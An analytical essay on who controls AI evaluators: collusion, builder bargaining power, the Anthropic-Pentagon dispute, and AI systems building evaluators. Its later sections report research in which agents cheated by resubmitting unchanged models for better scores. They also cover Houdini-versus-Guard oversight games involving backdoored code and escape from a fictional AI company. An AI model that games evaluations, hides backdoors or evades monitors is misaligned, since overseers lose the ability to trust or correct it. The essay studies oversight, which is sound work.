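Rewarding a supervisor for finding faults is also risky if the supervisor can invent them. If the ministry could inspect complete logs, it would have proof that the agents had skipped the check. A low "fairness" score from an LLM judge would not be proof of a fault, and a contractor paid for low scores would soon produce them whether or not the agents had done anything wrong.

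In Kessler's *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000), the supervisor monitors how hard the agent works, and the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra as long as others can verify the supervisor's report. In Tirole's model, the supervisor learns how easy the job is, and collusion can be costly even when others can verify his evidence. So the cost of collusion depends on what the evaluator is looking for, as well as whether anyone can verify what it finds.

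The supplier could also pay the contractor before there is any finding to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to deals in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. It shows that the principal can ignore such deals if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. An evaluator is cheap to run once it exists, but working out what to test for can take weeks of skilled work. A contractor who never writes the test for the skipped check leaves no false verdict to discover and can blame the omission on a lack of time.

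A supplier can bribe the contractor with a job next year or early access to its models, as well as with cash. Goodwill alone can have some effect, as when METR dropped a few weaker criticisms of AI companies. A senior official who works for the minister and has promised Parliament faster decisions could also offer to renew the contract in exchange for a higher pass rate. If the same company trained both the agents and the evaluator, it can influence the results without offering anyone anything.

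A secret is also easier to keep among two people than among a thousand. Suppose a supplier wants to corrupt human inspectors, and each person it approaches has an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of reporting the offer. If it approaches 1,000 inspectors, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If it approaches only the ministry's two contractors, the chance is 98%. The supplier would hardly need all 1,000 inspectors, but if it approached even 100, the chance would be only 37%.

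### Would a rival builder help?

Suppose the ministry hires a second builder who gains when the minister refuses a draft, perhaps because his firm then handles the claim itself. The original contractor's evaluator has passed 60 drafts, of which 30 are sound. The second builder proves that one of them is sound. Of the remaining 59, only 29 are sound, which is just under half, so the minister refuses all 59.

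The contractor can win some of them back only by revealing more, and the rival can then respond by revealing more too. As long as any group contains both sound and unsound drafts, either the contractor or the rival gains by telling the minister more about it. In this example, the contest ends only when she knows exactly which 30 drafts are sound.

The result depends on the builders wanting opposite things. If both earned a fee for each signed draft, neither would have a reason to expose the other's leniency, and they could settle on the evaluator that gets 60 signatures. Hiring a second contractor on the same terms as the first might therefore double the bill without changing the outcome.

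Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that competition among persuaders can either increase or reduce what the principal learns. But competing persuaders never reveal less than they would if they colluded, whatever they each want, if each can alone raise the principal's knowledge to any higher level they could have reached together, whatever the others reveal. This guarantee is modest, since colluding builders might reveal very little.

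A companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), covers persuaders who can run any test they like, including tests designed to complement a rival's. In that setting, more competition tends to produce more information. A second builder at the ministry would have much less freedom. He might need logs that the original contractor holds, or a model whose owner refuses him access. He might also build on a similar model and miss the same mistakes, as Goel and colleagues' work suggests.

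Suppliers can also compete by revealing how good their own products are. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyses persuaders who each want a decision-maker to choose their proposal. Each reveals more about his proposal as the number of competitors grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit, as that number approaches infinity. For a ministry choosing among three or four AI companies, this predicts sales presentations that are somewhat franker but still leave out a lot.

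*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021) found in a laboratory test that two persuaders revealed more in total than one did. The persuader who went first used a noisy test less often than a lone persuader did, the second tended to match the first, and the person they were trying to persuade earned more. The theory had predicted that two persuaders would reveal all the information, but they did not. The paper explains the gap with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

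## Can the principal replace the builders, and can the builders refuse?

The contractors in the economists' models get their way by controlling what the minister knows. They could also refuse her orders. If she told them to lower the pass mark before an election and they threatened to leave, the outcome would depend on how badly she needed them.

Influence over verdicts is the ability to change what an evaluator concludes, while bargaining power is the ability to get something from the principal by threatening to stop work. The engineer who wrote the Veterans Affairs tool had plenty of influence over verdicts but almost no bargaining power, since his employer dismissed him and kept the code. A technician who runs the ministry's servers and has never read the criteria may have little influence over verdicts, but he has bargaining power if only he can restart the system.

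A builder who secretly slants the evaluator's verdicts needs bargaining power only if the minister catches him, because until then she doesn't know there is anything to bargain about. If she can't run the evaluator without him, she may have to keep him on even after she catches him.

### What makes a builder hard to replace

Builders know many things about an evaluator that nobody has written down. Suppose one of the contractors added an odd sentence about rent paid in July to the ministry's prompt after a run of bad verdicts. A newcomer can't tell whether it is safe to delete. Similarly, if the contractors answered labellers' questions in a chat room, as OpenAI's researchers did, those answers helped define "well supported by the evidence", and the ministry probably didn't keep them.

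A shortage of rivals also makes a builder hard to replace. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only advanced AI model on the American military's classified networks (Axios, *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). A few days earlier, an official had conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

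Replacing an assistant may be slow even when a good rival exists. Joe Saunders, who runs a US government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* notes that swapping the model takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer.

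A slow handover lets the builder charge more. Suppose replacing the ministry's contractors would cost £400,000, counting new labels, a second set of fees and the mistakes a new evaluator would make in its first year. The contractors could then raise their price by almost £400,000 before the minister would gain by replacing them. They could also ask for something other than money, such as a promise never to use the evaluator on asylum claims.

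All this assumes that the builders act together. If one contractor walks out and the other stays to explain the sentence about July, the minister loses much less.

### How much of the value could the builders claim?

In *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group produces among its members. The method treats the members as entering a room one at a time, in random order, each adding some value on arrival. A member's Shapley value is the average of what that member adds over all the possible orders.

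Suppose a working evaluator is worth 1. It needs the minister, who has the cases and the authority, and it needs a builder. Two builders, A and B, are available, and either could do the job alone. There are six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Whose arrival completes the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Minister, A, B | A |
| Minister, B, A | B |
| A, minister, B | Minister |
| A, B, minister | Minister |
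| B, minister, A | Minister |
| B, A, minister | Minister |

The minister completes the evaluator in four of the six orders, so her Shapley value is two thirds, and each builder gets one sixth. With n interchangeable builders, she completes it unless she arrives before all of them, which happens once in every n + 1 orders. Her share is therefore:

n / (n + 1)

The minister gets 1/2 if there is one builder and 10/11 if there are ten. Each of the ten builders gets only 1/110, because a builder adds something only if he arrives after the minister and before every other builder.

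Now suppose that she needs all ten, because each understands a different part of the evaluator. Whoever arrives last completes it, and each of the 11 people is equally likely to be last. The minister and the builders therefore get 1/11 each, and the builders together get 10/11. If she needs any k of the n builders, her share is:

(n − k + 1) / (n + 1)

So a small staff has a great deal of bargaining power unless its members can do each other's jobs. If a minister paid for good documentation and had each contractor learn the other's work, she would reduce k from two to one and raise her share from one third to two thirds.

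By this measure, forming a union helps builders who are easy to replace and hurts those who aren't. If ten interchangeable builders agree to bargain as one, the minister faces a single builder and her share falls from 10/11 to a half. But if all ten were already necessary, a union reduces their combined share from 10/11 to a half, because they then have one chance to block the deal instead of ten.

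The minister also does better if she can manage without any builder. Suppose officials working by hand could provide 0.4 of the evaluator's value. She and a single builder then divide only the remaining 0.6 equally, so she ends up with 0.7. But with 30,000 AI agents to check, working by hand would be worth very little.

The Shapley value is a benchmark and doesn't predict what anyone will be paid. It assumes that people reach a deal and that everyone is free to leave, but engineers who work for a dictator may not be. It also ignores time. A minister who could choose among ten builders over the next two years may have only one available this week.

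### Staff who refused

No builders of an evaluator seem to have publicly refused to work for a government. The nearest evidence comes from disputes over other AI systems.

| Dispute | Who objected | Outcome | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | More than 4,000 of about 85,000 employees signed a letter, and about a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse in 2019 | The Pentagon moved the work to other companies |
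| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave | The board brought back its chief executive within five days | The board found two interim chief executives but no new staff |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | One company, over two uses of its model | The Pentagon banned the company's products | Seven companies signed agreements within about two months |

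Project Maven used AI to pick out objects in video from military drones. Google employees who opposed the company's work on it wrote a letter saying that Google shouldn't be in the business of war. Fewer than 5% of employees signed the letter, but Google was competing with its rivals for engineers, and it gave in to the protesters within three months of the project becoming public.

The protesters changed Google's decision but did not stop the Pentagon, which lost one supplier for several years. Maven grew into a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. The software company Palantir now runs it and has related contracts that could be worth more than $1 billion, according to Military Times. In 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. In May 2026, it was among the companies that agreed to put their models on classified networks, as Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon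 inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*.

The board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Over the next three days, almost all the staff, about 700 people, signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had said it would hire them all, so they could leave without losing pay. The board could have replaced a few dozen people, but not 700, and three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left.

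The staff may have acted out of loyalty or because they thought the board had made a mistake. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Whatever their reasons, they rescued the chief executive by overruling the directors whose job was to check him. This is a reason to doubt that engineers will restrain a powerful leader.

The threat to leave forced the board to act. An open letter such as "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) can show a principal that builders agree with one another, but he has to look for replacements only if they are ready to stop work.

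### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what happens when a whole company refuses. According to Anthropic's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and that September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons.

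The Pentagon had started looking for a substitute before the talks collapsed. On 23 February 2026 a defence official confirmed that Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Four days later, President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract, from the government's supply chain. In March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

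OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon and claimed stronger safeguards than Anthropic had asked for, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Technology workers urged Amazon and Microsoft to follow Anthropic's example. By May the Pentagon had its seven agreements.

Claude was hard to remove. One official told Reuters, in a report carried by Military Times, that staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some searches Claude used to do. Palantir had built parts of Maven with Anthropic's coding tool and would have to rebuild them. Some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the change, and the chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, expecting the two sides to settle. The Pentagon also allowed rare exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Financial Express'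 *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*.

Some of Anthropic's bargaining power came from Pentagon employees who liked its product and stalled on its behalf. In 2026, human subordinates could still obstruct an order from the defence secretary, but these employees only delayed it. One official said that "no one wants to end their career over this."

In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the Maven work had moved months before. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on any single model (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By then the Pentagon had added Grok and ChatGPT to its general AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). If each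 of the Pentagon's seven new suppliers could do the whole job alone, which is doubtful, its Shapley share would have risen from 1/2 to 7/8.

Outsiders still can't say exactly when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. The Pentagon told the BBC in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several people familiar with the matter said that Claude had been in use until the previous week, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's account, though he had a reason to make the change sound easy and Anthropic's admirers had the opposite incentive.

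It is also unclear how much the military lost. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. One official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. But he blamed the government's portal, where he couldn't build agents or connect the AI to his email, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude was the better model.

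The courts have split over the ban. In August a federal judge in California struck down a parallel designation made under a different law, which requires the involvement of an "adversary". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's worry that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a system built on Claude might fail to act when a commander needed it.

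That reasoning would apply to an evaluator too. The statute covers anyone who may "manipulate" how a product works, and according to National Law Review, the majority held that it doesn't require bad intentions. A company that openly trains a limit into its model can therefore fall under the same law as a saboteur who hides one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

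On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. On the same day, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he ruled out war and supply chain work, which left some room for other uses (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

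Anthropic didn't get the Pentagon to accept its two limits, and it says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It could still afford to refuse because it had so many other customers. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The ministry's two contractors, who may have no other client, would find it much harder to refuse.

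### Why a ruler might want worse builders

A ruler who can't easily replace his builders might try to hire people who won't turn on him. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin examined how this can mean hiring less competent people. The political scientist Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of how autocrats trade loyalty against competence.

A vizier, or chief minister, helps the dictator by working out which enemies are dangerous. The same skill tells him when an enemy is strong enough to be worth joining. Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose one plotter in five is strong enough to win. A vizier who joins a strong plotter gains 10, and one who joins a weak plotter loses 5 when the plot fails. A vizier who can't tell them apart can expect, if he betrays the dictator:

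0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2

A mediocre vizier stays loyal for almost any salary. An able vizier recognises a strong plotter and joins him unless loyalty pays at least 10, so a dictator who pays less loses the able vizier when he needs the vizier most. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak ones, choose mediocre and loyal subordinates.

An engineer who understands an evaluator well enough to find a hidden bias could also plant one, and he can judge better than anyone whether it would be noticed. A ruler can reduce this risk by hiring less capable engineers, but they will make more accidental mistakes. This may be a bad trade if he uses the evaluator to check thousands of AI agents, since nobody else is likely to catch those mistakes.

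In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the model's authors calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work and is often impractical for precise forecasts. It also fits AI evaluators imperfectly, because its vizier needs a plotter to join, while an engineer can slant an evaluator alone. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression makes losing power worse for a ruler, so he puts even more weight on loyalty, which leads to bad decisions and further repression. If that is right, the rulers who most need a good evaluator may be the least willing to let capable people build it.

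A subordinate's alternatives also matter. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models a subordinate who decides in each period how loyal to be, and this loyalty determines the dictator's chance of survival. A subordinate who would do equally well under the next ruler has little reason to protect the current one. Good AI engineers have unusually strong alternatives, as OpenAI's board discovered when Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff.

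### What it costs to keep a small group loyal

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors call the people who have some say in choosing a leader the selectorate, and the part of it whose support the leader needs the winning coalition. A leader can spend money on private rewards for the coalition or on public goods, such as roads and courts, that benefit everyone.

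A ruler who has £100 million to spend and needs a million supporters can give each of them only £100, and they would probably prefer good roads. If he needs only ten supporters, each can receive £10 million and won't care much about roads. Leaders who depend on small coalitions therefore tend to buy loyalty with private rewards. A ruler who replaced his officials with AI systems and ten builders would have a strong reason to make those ten people rich.

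How much the principal must pay the builders depends on how many other people could replace them. In the theory, a supporter who helps a challenger into power can't be sure of a place in the new coalition. If there are ten places and 10,000 people who could fill them, his long-run chance of keeping one is about one in 1,000, so he will stay with the current ruler. If only 12 people can do the job, his chance is ten in 12, and a rival can tempt him far more easily. A ruler is therefore worst off when he depends on a small group of builders and hardly anyone else could do their work.

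The theory describes political supporters, and an engineer may not think of himself as one. He could also take the money and still slant the evaluator if he thought no one would find out. But private rewards would make him less likely to speak up about how the ruler treats everyone else.

### Ten engineers or a thousand officials

Thousands of soldiers and officials used to restrain rulers by refusing orders or exposing them. Suppose a ruler wants his evaluator to mark down every civil servant who signed a certain petition. Each person who would have to know about the order refuses or leaks it with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people does so is:

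1 − 0.95ⁿ

This probability is 40% for ten engineers, 99.4% for 100 officials, and almost 100% for 1,000. By this measure the ruler gains a great deal by relying on engineers, because he now gets away with the order more often than not.

Refusing and leaking aren't equally useful, although the calculation treats them as if they were. One person can expose an order if a newspaper or a court is free to act on the leak, but one person's refusal stops the order only if the ruler can't do without him. A single employee seems to have been able to change Grok's prompt, so if nine out of ten engineers refused to alter an evaluator, the tenth could still do it. A thousand officials acting independently aren't much better at blocking an order, because only about 50 would refuse, and a tax office can still collect taxes without 5% of its staff.

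People don't decide independently, though. If each of OpenAI's 770 employees had had an independent 5% chance of signing, about 39 would have signed. Instead more than 700 did, presumably because each signature made the next one safer. Silence spreads in the same way. In the extreme case where everyone makes the same choice, there is a 5% chance that all of them refuse and a 95% chance that none do, whether there are ten people or a thousand.

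The ruler also chooses whom he employs. He could spend a month investigating each of ten engineers, reading their messages and talking to their old friends. If this cut each engineer's chance of defying him from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one would defy him would fall from 40% to under 10%. With 1,000 officials, even a 1% chance each would make it almost certain that at least one refused or leaked, and he couldn't investigate them all so thoroughly.

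A small group can agree to refuse more easily than a large one, but it is also easier for a ruler to bribe or coerce. Ten engineers can meet privately and agree that none of them will work on the evaluator, whereas a thousand officials could hardly discuss such a plan without an informer hearing of it. At £1 million each, however, the ruler could buy the engineers' agreement for £10 million, compared with £1 billion for the officials. He could also post guards outside the engineers' homes or quietly take their passports.

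The engineers can also stall, as the Pentagon's staff did. If they told a ruler that a new criterion would take six weeks to test, he probably couldn't tell whether they were being careful or disobedient. A colonel ordered to march on a radio station has less room for excuses. The ruler could ask another engineer for an opinion, if he had one who wasn't involved in building the assistants.

### How many signatures should a change need?

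The power to refuse can do harm, even though the ruler's petition order makes refusal look admirable. When the appeals court upheld the ban on Anthropic, Michael was pleased that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk. A democratic government has reason to worry if an unelected supplier such as Anthropic can decide what the government's defence systems will do. Someone who fears mass surveillance might be glad that a company refused to help with it. Both are responding to the same power, and they would probably swap sides if a supplier refused to let its model be used to investigate corruption.

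Openness makes some difference, because the principal can respond to a refusal it knows about. Anthropic stated its two limits, so the Pentagon could argue against them, go to court and find other suppliers. A contractor who secretly marks down one party's supporters gives no one that chance, even if he sincerely believes he is protecting the country.

An organisation can also decide in advance how much power to give its builders. Suppose ten builders maintain an evaluator, and a change takes effect only after a set number of them sign it. If the evaluator is useless without such changes, the Shapley formula gives the principal's share of the value. The 5% assumption gives the chance that refusals block an improper order.

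| Signatures needed out of ten | Principal's share of the value | Chance that refusals block an improper order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | Practically zero |
| 5 | 55% | About 3 in a million |
| 8 | 27% | 1.2% |
| 9 | 18% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 9% | 40% |

On these assumptions, the principal gives up a lot of bargaining power before she gets much protection from the builders' consciences. Requiring five signatures loses her more than a third of the value and blocks almost no bad orders. Requiring ten would stop a bad order 40% of the time, but would also let any one builder hold up an urgent correction until he got a pay rise. If builders tend to refuse together, as they did at OpenAI, requiring five signatures could protect her much more than the table shows.

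A rule that lets any builder report an order to a court or a parliamentary committee looks like a better option. It gives the same 40% chance that somebody outside will hear of the order, and the principal can still make ordinary changes with one signature. A ruler who intends to give improper orders won't adopt such a rule, so a parliament or a court would have to impose it before he has the evaluator he wants.

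## Can AI systems build the evaluators instead of people?

A ruler who fears that his engineers will refuse, leak or demand more money can have AI systems do their work. This is more drastic than changing how many engineers must sign. The staff who build his evaluators might then shrink from ten people to two, and eventually to nobody.

At the ministry, the minister would type one sentence asking for an evaluator that checks whether drafts follow benefit law. An AI system would read the statutes and court rulings, write the criteria, invent 10,000 claims with sound and unsound decisions, train a model on them and test it against old appeals. When the law changed, the system would repeat this over a weekend. Nobody would need to know why the old prompt mentioned rent paid in July, because the new evaluator would have a new prompt. The contractors could still threaten to leave, but their departure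 would make little difference to the minister.

This is the strongest form of the removal thesis because it only requires AI systems to do each part of a builder's job about as well as the contractors do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives one sign of how quickly they are improving. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

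### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The most direct evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers tested whether AI agents could train other models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the agent's code against the rules. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the model. The agents shared what they had learned and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

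For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that rose from 60% to 80% on a test closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives uneven progress a lower score. With two tests, a method that closed 50% of the gap on both would score 0.5, while one that closed 90% on the first and 10% on the second would score 0.3.

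The agents reduced all ten failures. Their methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had submitted 30 ideas, after up to eight hours' work each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the hardware used to train the models.

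Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the humans couldn't test an idea and revise it. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high.

A smaller test comes closer to one generation of AI building the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 did a recognisable part of the Anthropic training staff's job, but it didn't replace them, because the early version had already received some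 training in good behaviour and the audit covered only those ten failures.

People still chose the ten failures, the tests and the geometric mean. Those choices mattered because when agents trained against a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans should keep choosing or building the tests while agents search for methods that pass them. At the ministry, the contractors would then keep what was already the most powerful part of their job, deciding what counts as a sound draft.

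The researchers excluded 39 of 1,601 attempts because the agents had cheated, in most cases by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. However, Opus 4.8 made the final decision on whether an agent running on Opus 4.8 had cheated, so any trick that the model tends to overlook would be missing from the count.

### Who says Claude leads 26% of the work?

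Anthropic tries to track how much of its own research is automated with its R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. None of the work had reached AL5.

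The odds that Claude led a given piece of work rose from less than 1:99 to about 1:3 in six months, a factor of at least 35. A supporter of the removal thesis could point out that if the odds rose by the same factor again, Claude would lead more than 90% of the work by February 2027. However, two measurements are a poor basis for a forecast, and the remaining tasks may be harder to hand over. Anthropic also expects its figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down.

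An AI evaluator produced the index itself. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how the company carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. If an engineer had the decisive idea but nobody wrote it down, the rater may have credited Claude. It could also have made the opposite mistake, and the published figures don't show which is more common.

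METR examined the evidence behind these figures, but Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers speed up, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

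METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If two groups of specialists with access to the company's private data can't be sure how far automation has gone, a minister can't be sure from the headline figure either.

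### When there is no score to chase

The agents in Chen's study always knew their score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model, Opus 4.8, two problems that had no score, each the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents had six days and $3,000 of credit for running AI models, plus money for computing. The researchers who wrote those papers, and had spent months on the questions, then marked the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

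The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit for AI models unspent.

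The AI reviewers' performance is encouraging for AI evaluators. The agents sent them drafts dozens of times, and they never accepted one. They also raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, so they could identify at least some of what was wrong with the research. But the agents couldn't fix these problems, and responded by adding caveats and carrying on.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to try more papers and newer models, and the newer models may do better.

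Building an evaluator involves some work that can be scored and some that can't. If officials have already labelled 5,000 drafts as sound or unsound, an AI system can try hundreds of prompts and training methods and keep whichever agrees with the labels most often. But it can't use a score to decide whether "well supported by the evidence" should cover a claimant who has lost her payslips, or whether the labels are fair to her. It could write a plausible answer in seconds, and that answer would become the ministry's policy if the minister didn't examine it closely.

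### Who checked the first one?

Even if AI systems learn to make those choices too, the minister still has to decide whether to trust the new evaluator. She could ask last year's evaluator to test it, but she trusted that one because an earlier one had passed it. The chain leads back to an evaluator that people built and checked. Any flaw in that first evaluator could have affected every approval since, and reading the newest evaluator's code might not reveal it, much as Ken Thompson argued about compilers, the programs that turn source code into software.

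In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute describe a chain in which Agent 0 helps people assess whether Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 helps to assess Agent 2, and so on. People do less of the work at each stage. The plan needs Agent 0 to be honest, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that it can fail even if every agent is honest.

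Their reason is that people train the agents on human approval, so training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining mistakes may be ones that no human would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Agents that share weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, may also make the same mistakes. Suppose three evaluators each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 1 case out of 1,000. If they are copies of one model and always miss the same things, that rises to 100 cases out of 1,000. A principal who sees three approvals can't tell whether the evaluators' mistakes are independent.

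Bowkis and colleagues are writing about AI systems that are too dangerous to test by releasing them. The ministry is in a better position, because claimants can appeal and the results will expose some of the evaluator's mistakes. But a ruler who uses an evaluator to decide which generals are loyal gets no such correction, because it is hard to tell whether an imprisoned general was loyal.

### Putting odds on the chain

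Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain of this kind would hold if the stronger system were trying to break it. They had language models play games between a "Houdini", which tries to defeat oversight, and a "Guard", which tries to stop it. They gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

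A Guard rated 400 points below its Houdini wins one game in 11. The researchers also measured how skill in each role rose with a model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models.

In a nested chain, a trusted Guard checks a somewhat stronger model, which then becomes the Guard for a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed. The researchers used their measurements to estimate the chance of success when the last model's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's, with the best number of steps for each game:

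| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Pass as one of the villagers while eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful function in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

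More checks don't always help. Suppose that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead of the Guard in general ability, a single check succeeds 50% of the time. If two checks cover 200 points each, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four checks of 100 points each, all four succeed 52% of the time. If Guards have no initial advantage, one check succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two only 6%. An intermediate evaluator is useful when catching a trick is easier than hiding one, but each additional evaluator adds another chance to fail.

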